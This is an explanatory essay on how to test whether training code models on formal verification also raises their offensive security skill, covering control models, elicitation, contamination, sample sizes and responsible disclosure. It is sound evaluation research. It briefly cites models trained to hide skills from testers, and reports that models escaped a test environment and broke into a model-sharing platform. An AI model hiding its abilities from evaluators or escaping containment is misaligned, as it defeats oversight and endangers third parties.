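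After fine-tuning on these examples, the team tried two further methods. The first was reinforcement learning with GRPO, the method used for several of the verification-trained models. A program earned a reward of 0.5 if it worked but failed the security tests, and 1 if it also passed them. In the second, a copy of the model received hints about the security risk, and the model learned to imitate the copy's answers without seeing the hints.

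Training also improved results on tasks outside the training set. On BaxBench, a separate benchmark in which models build the server side of web applications, the share of programs that were both working and secure rose by 6.9 percentage points. On SusVibes, another benchmark kept out of training, it rose by 11.5 points for categories of weakness not covered in training. Every trained version also beat the original on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 general software issues, by up to 4.1 points, or about 20 issues.

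So specialised security training can improve general coding, or at least need not damage it, but learning about security may not have caused the improvement. All the training mixtures included demonstrations of an agent successfully changing or building real software, which is good practice for SWE-bench whether or not the software is secure. The same problem applies to the patch training by Ma and colleagues.

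Some of the detailed results suggest that the two skills are separable. One version, trained only on secure solutions without the planning and testing tasks, became better at writing working programs but not reliably better at writing secure ones. Wang, Peng and colleagues suggest that it had copied how the examples implemented features without learning to think about risks. The method using hints improved security but made the programs less likely to work, which the researchers attribute to the model concentrating too much on security.

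Writing working code and writing secure code are closely related skills, but training could improve one while the other stayed level or fell. A similar split between verification and attack skills would not be surprising. The outcome also depended as much on the form of the training as on its subject. Fine-tuning on a mixture of about the same size, but without the planning and testing tasks, gave worse security results. A finding about one verification-trained model might therefore not apply to another trained on different tasks.

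The examples in which the model wrote security tests come closest to offensive work. To write a test that a vulnerable program fails and a secure one passes, the model has to work out how the weakness affects the program when it runs. CyberGym similarly requires an input that crashes the faulty version but not the repaired one. In both SecureVibe and CyberGym's main task, the model receives a description of the weakness. Wang, Peng and colleagues used benchmarks of secure and general coding, which do not show whether practice at writing these tests made the model better at reproducing or exploiting vulnerabilities.

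## What the missing evaluations would need to measure

The SecureVibe study compared a model with trained versions of itself, and a study of how verification training affects attack skill should start the same way. But a before-and-after comparison can't show which part of the training changed the score. The SecureVibe models and Ma and colleagues' patch-writing model had also practised ordinary software work. A test of separability therefore needs three models with the same starting weights: the original, a copy trained on verification, and a control copy given an equal amount of training on ordinary code.

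### Comparing verification with ordinary training

A copy trained on verification also practises reading error messages, revising failed attempts and using tools, all of which help in a security test. If the control gets the same amount of practice with the same tools, but with unit tests in place of the verifier, these benefits should appear in both copies. Ma and colleagues matched conditions this carefully when comparing rewards, but nobody has yet done so when comparing training subjects.

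Suppose the original model reproduces 20% of a set of vulnerabilities, the verification-trained copy 26%, and a control copy trained on ordinary code 25%. Someone comparing the model only before and after verification training would attribute the whole six-point gain to verification, even though ordinary code training also produced a five-point gain.

| Offensive score of the verification-trained copy | Offensive score of the control | Meaning |
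|---|---|---|
| Same as the original | Same as the original | The skills are separable, at least for this stage of an attack |
| Higher | Higher by the same amount | Further training on code raises offensive skill, whether or not it involves proofs |
| Higher | Same as the original | Verification training itself raises offensive skill |
| Same as the original | Higher | The skills are separable, and ordinary code training carries more risk |
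| Lower | Same or higher | Verification training has removed some offensive skill, or hidden it |

These interpretations assume that the verification-trained copy improved much more at verification than the control did. Otherwise the experiment hasn't tested the question, so all three models must also be tested on verification. If both copies improve equally at attacks, the verification-trained model is still a better attacker than the original, and its developer has to account for that. But a safety rule aimed only at verification training wouldn't address the cause of the improvement.

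Gains on different benchmarks are also hard to compare, because 20 points on DafnyBench and 3 points on CyberGym are not in the same units. One solution is to test a larger model from the same family as a reference. If verification training makes a small model as good as the larger one at proofs but closes hardly any of the gap at attacks, the skills are separable enough to matter to a developer.

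Each kind of training also needs several runs. Two runs on similar data can turn out differently by chance, so testing a single verification-trained model would only provide evidence about that model. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) compared two ways of compressing a model. Changing only the random sample of data used in the compression reversed which method scored higher in 5 of 8 tests.

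The closest published precedent is OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), which tested the open-weight model gpt-oss before and after training it directly on security competition problems. Its score on professional-level problems rose slightly, by less than the margin of error. On simulated networks, every version scored zero unless it received hints. The study had no control model trained on something else, and gpt-oss, a 2025 model, had already been trained extensively as an agent.

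If training aimed at security barely moved the score, any side effect of verification training could be even smaller, and a small study would miss it. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that dangerous skills could arise as "a byproduct of fine-tuning for benign capabilities".

### Separate scores for separate skills

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises evaluators to measure the parts of a skill separately. The network consists of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union. The advice fits here because verification training could affect each stage of an attack differently. Exploitation, for instance, often depends on a program's memory layout, which Dafny hides from the programmer.

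A score that combines finding and exploiting flaws could hide a large change in one of the two skills. Suppose training raises the share of flaws a model finds from 10% to 20%, while the share of known flaws it can exploit stays at 5%. If the two steps are independent, the share of flaws it both finds and exploits rises from 0.5% to 1%. In a test with 200 flaws, that is an average of two successes instead of one, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

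Reproducing a flaw needs a separate score from finding one, because in reproduction the model already has a description of the flaw. If finding improves but reproduction doesn't, the model has probably become better at knowing where to look. If reproduction improves, it has become better at working out an input that reaches the flaw.

A score for finding flaws means little without a count of false alarms, since a model that flags every function will find every flaw. For example, a model tested on 1,000 functions, 20 of them flawed, might flag 18 of the flawed functions and 98 sound ones before training, so about 16% of its flags would be right. If it flagged the same 18 but only 20 sound ones after training, about 47% would be right. The model would have found no more flaws, but a defender or an attacker would have about a third as many flags to check.

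Verification training could raise or lower the false alarm rate. TopoVerus correctly classified one overflow warning as false, while most of Leanstral's flags were wrong. Testers can measure the rate by including repaired versions of the faulty programs. A model that flags both versions is responding to suspicious-looking code rather than to the fault itself.

The evaluations should also measure how well models repair flaws, because developers need to know whether the training helps attackers or defenders more. If models get better at finding and repairing flaws but not at exploiting them, the training mainly helps defenders. A repair should count only if it removes the flaw and leaves the program working. Otherwise, a model could score well by deleting the affected feature.

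### Testing a specialised model fairly

Narrow training can damage a model's ability to follow instructions or use tools. A verification-trained model might answer a question about a C program with a Dafny proof, and a tester who recorded only the failure would underestimate the model. Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's best performance, for instance with better prompts, tools or a little further training. According to UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, research suggests that elicitation can improve results as much as multiplying training compute by five to twenty.

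METR (2024), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, recommends at least basic fine-tuning for instruction following and tool use before a test. Its guidelines then sort the remaining failures by how easily someone could fix them. Here is how that might work for a verification-trained model:

| METR's category | Invented example | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious: easy to fix, and the fix works on almost any task | The model writes its commands in the format of its old training environment | Correct it and run the task again |
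| Trade-off: a fix for one task may cause trouble on another | The model uses up its budget trying to prove a property that is false | Correct it, or try to fix it on practice tasks and count what remains |
| Real: no obvious fix | The model misunderstands how the program uses memory | Try to fix it on practice tasks, then count it as a failure |

METR calls these categories informed guesses and had not tested them experimentally. Sorting failures into them also takes judgement, so the people doing it shouldn't know which model produced each failure.

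All three models should receive the same corrections and the same basic fine-tuning. Fine-tuning could change what the models can do, so testers should report scores from before and after it. The earlier scores show what someone would get by simply downloading the model, and the later ones what a more determined user could get. UK AISI similarly matches elicitation to the skills and resources of different kinds of attacker. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for much the same and lists fine-tuning among its example methods.

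Prompting alone may not reveal everything a model can do. For *The Elicitation Game*, researchers trained models to hide skills and then tried to recover them, and on a code-writing task only fine-tuning worked. Skills damaged by accident in narrow training may be easier to recover than skills hidden on purpose, but the result is still a good reason not to rely on prompts. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* notes that fine-tuning can also fail, for example because the model needs more examples than the testers have. A low score is therefore always a lower bound on what the model can do.

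Testers can detect the problem with little effort by giving both models harmless tasks in the same format. If the verification-trained copy is worse than the original at opening files, running programs and reporting their output, its security score is hard to interpret. Testers who run a model on their own computers should also check that they can reproduce its published verification score. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that faulty settings can degrade a self-hosted model without evaluators noticing.

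### Tasks the model has already seen

Security benchmarks draw on public software, so a model's training data may describe a flaw or include its repair. If the original model was trained on this material, all three models share the advantage and it partly cancels out. The problem is worse if only one of the copies was trained on it. That copy is more likely to be the control, because ordinary code from public projects often includes repairs of old vulnerabilities. Memorization would then raise the control's score and could hide a real effect of verification training.

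Testers can reduce this risk by removing the benchmark's projects from both sets of training data. They can also use private tasks, or flaws that became public only after the models' training data was collected. NIST, the US standards agency, has started a programme that tests models on unseen data, but according to Defense One (2026) it covers only image tasks so far. METR recommends looking for specific evidence of memorisation, such as long verbatim quotations from a known solution, before excluding a task on which a model did well.

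### A specialist inside a larger system

A model that is weak on its own may still help a stronger one. In 165 of 1,589 held-out code-generation attempts, Ma and colleagues' main model wrote a program that failed to verify, but the version with the proof specialist's annotations verified. The benefit depended on the specialist's size, and one with 1.7 billion parameters made no difference. TopoVerus's counterexamples helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 repair proofs, although TopoVerus was much weaker than Sonnet on real systems code.

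An attacker could combine models, so testing the specialist alone isn't enough. The missing evaluations would also need to measure how well a strong general-purpose model does on the same security tasks when it is helped in turn by the original model, the control, and the verification-trained copy. Each combination needs the same total budget. Without the first two for comparison, researchers might credit verification training with a benefit that any helper would have brought.

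Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that safety research should measure uplift, the extra ability to cause harm that a model gives someone beyond what conventional tools allow. For an openly released specialist model, a sensible baseline today would also include the other models anyone can download. If a verification-trained model gives attackers no ability beyond what the best of those models provide, releasing it changes little, even if its training made it better at offensive security than the model it came from.

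### How many tasks a comparison needs

Scores vary by chance, so a small difference between two models may mean nothing. If two independent runs both succeed at a rate near *p* on *n* tasks, the 95% margin of error on the difference between them is

```
margin = 1.96 × sqrt(2 × p × (1 - p) / n)
```

The 2 is there because both runs contribute noise. With a success rate near 20%, the margin is about 7.8 percentage points for 200 tasks and 2.9 for CyberGym's 1,507. Suppose a score rises from 20% to 25% after verification training. With 200 tasks, the true change could be from a fall of about 3 points to a rise of about 13. With 1,507 tasks, it is probably a rise of between 2 and 8 points, which is good evidence of a real gain.

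A study needs to be more sensitive than these margins suggest. If the true gain exactly equals the margin, the observed gain will fall short of it about half the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gain, the gain has to be about 2.8 standard errors:

| Tasks in the final test | 95% margin | Gain detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 7.8 points | 11.2 points |
| 452 (30% of CyberGym) | 5.2 points | 7.5 points |
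| 1,507 (all of CyberGym) | 2.9 points | 4.1 points |

The middle row shows how much elicitation can widen the margin of error. The International Network advises testers never to adjust prompts or settings on the tasks they use for the final score. It suggests starting with 70–80% of tasks for tuning and 20–30% for the final test, though it adds that a large benchmark needs a smaller share for tuning. Using that starting split on CyberGym would nearly double the margin of error.

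Giving all the models the same tasks helps. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing two models task by task, because some tasks are hard for both and their difficulty then cancels out. When the scores are close, the margin depends on *d*, the share of tasks that one model solves and the other doesn't:

```
paired margin = 1.96 × sqrt(d / n)
```

If the two models' successes are unrelated, *d* is 32% at a 20% success rate, and the margins are the same as before. If *d* is 12%, the margins shrink to 4.8 points for 200 tasks and 1.7 points for 1,507. Twelve percent is the median in Singh's collection of 1,707 comparisons between models and their compressed versions. Copies of a model trained differently would probably disagree more often.

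Repeating each task also helps, since a model may solve it on one attempt and fail on the next. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that the noise between attempts is usually larger than the noise from the choice of questions. In Miller's example with 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question instead of one cuts the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

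But the margins can also be too small. If many tasks come from the same software project, a model that handles that project well will solve several of them together, so the test has fewer independent tasks than it appears to. On one reading comprehension test, where several questions share a passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent.

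### When the scores show no difference

A finding of "no significant difference" would not show that verification training leaves offensive skill unchanged, because any effect will fail to reach significance if there are few enough tasks. Suppose the original model and the verification-trained copy both solve exactly 20% of 200 tasks. The margin of error on the difference is 7.8 points, so the true rate could have risen to almost 28%, which would mean nearly 40% more working attacks.

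In Ma and colleagues' experiment without the proof specialist, the share of attempts with a fully verified program rose from 84.4% to 89.9% during patch training, while the share of real issues resolved had no reliable trend (*p* = 0.67). This doesn't establish that the two skills are separable, because 109 issues are too few to rule out a useful gain in resolving them.

An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out a difference large enough to matter. The researchers choose a limit, say 3 points, and run two one-sided tests, one to rule out a rise of 3 points or more and the other a fall of 3 points or more. If both succeed, the scores are equivalent within that limit. This is the same as requiring the whole 90% confidence interval to lie between −3 and +3.

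With 200 tasks and independent runs, the 90% interval extends 6.6 points on either side of the observed difference, so even identical scores would fail the test. With 1,507 tasks, it extends 2.4 points, and the scores pass if they are within 0.6 points of each other. The full test needs about 3,050 tasks for an 80% chance of passing when the true difference is zero, while ruling out only a rise needs about 2,200. Singh's planning formula gives about 2,200 for the full test too, but the chance of passing would then be only about 60%. If the tasks are paired and outcomes differ on 12% of them, the full test needs about 1,140, so CyberGym would be large enough.

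Researchers have to choose the limit before they see the results, and it should come from what would matter in practice, such as the gain an attacker would get from switching to the next best open model. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) points out that a limit derived from the data shows only which effects the study rules out and doesn't establish equivalence. With more than 11,000 paired trials, *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) could find statistically significant effects that were far too small to matter, so it reports how tightly the data bound the effect. A study of offensive skill could report both the limit chosen in advance and the tightest bound the data support.

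A finding of no effect is more convincing if the same test can detect a known one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a method that compares two samples from the same model, which should show no difference, and also includes cases with a known difference. For security tests, a suitable known difference would be the one between minimal and extended reasoning in the same model, since GPT-5's CyberGym score nearly tripled from the first setting to the second.

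A model's total score can also stay about the same when it improves on some tasks and gets worse on others. In one of Singh's comparisons, two versions of a model scored within 0.6 points of each other on 1,000 mathematics problems, but only the first version solved 9.1% of the problems and only the second solved another 8.5%. Verification training might improve a model on arithmetic overflows and make it worse on other faults, so testers should report how many tasks of each kind the model gained and lost.

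Testing separate scores also raises the risk of false positives. Researchers who test five unrelated scores at the usual 5% level have a 23% chance of at least one. They should name the most important comparison in advance and correct for the others. The International Network recommends preregistration, in which researchers settle their methods and objectives before collecting data.

### Who could run the tests

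The teams that trained the models are best placed to make a control, because they have the starting weights and the training code. For small models, this need not take much compute or data. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned TopoVerus on four graphics cards and used 249 programs for the reinforcement learning. Their training code is public, so an outside group could also make a control.

University teams may lack security expertise or a properly isolated network, though. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* mentions reports that OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. A small specialist model is much less likely to do that, but a strong general-purpose model working with it might. Government institutes such as AISI already have suitable test networks, so it would make sense for the developers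 to supply the three models and an institute to run the security tests.

The European Union's code requires outside evaluation in some cases, but the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes an exemption for models that are "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply. The comparison rests partly on benchmark scores, which could miss a change in one specialised skill if the benchmarks are general.

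### Publishing results without helping attackers

Readers need the success rates, margins of error, elicitation methods and model versions, but not working exploits or step-by-step logs. Singh recommends publishing every model output so that others can check a claim of equivalence, but in a security test an output may be an attack. A list of which tasks each model passed or failed is enough to repeat the paired calculations, and code numbers can replace the names of private tasks.

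Wallace and colleagues kept the weights of their security-trained model private and described its training only in general terms. If testers find unknown flaws in real software, they should report them privately to the maintainers and publish at most a count until users have had time to install the fixes.

A result showing that verification training raises offensive skill would help attackers choose which models to try. Developers need the same result to decide whether to release their next model. Testers could tell the affected developers first and publish the overall figures later, as security researchers commonly do with software flaws. The delay would protect very little for models whose weights are already public.

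Outsiders can't check a summary of the test runs if they aren't allowed to see the logs. METR's guidelines suggest that a third party read the logs and confirm that the evaluators handled failures properly. A government institute could do this in confidence and publish its conclusion alongside the scores.
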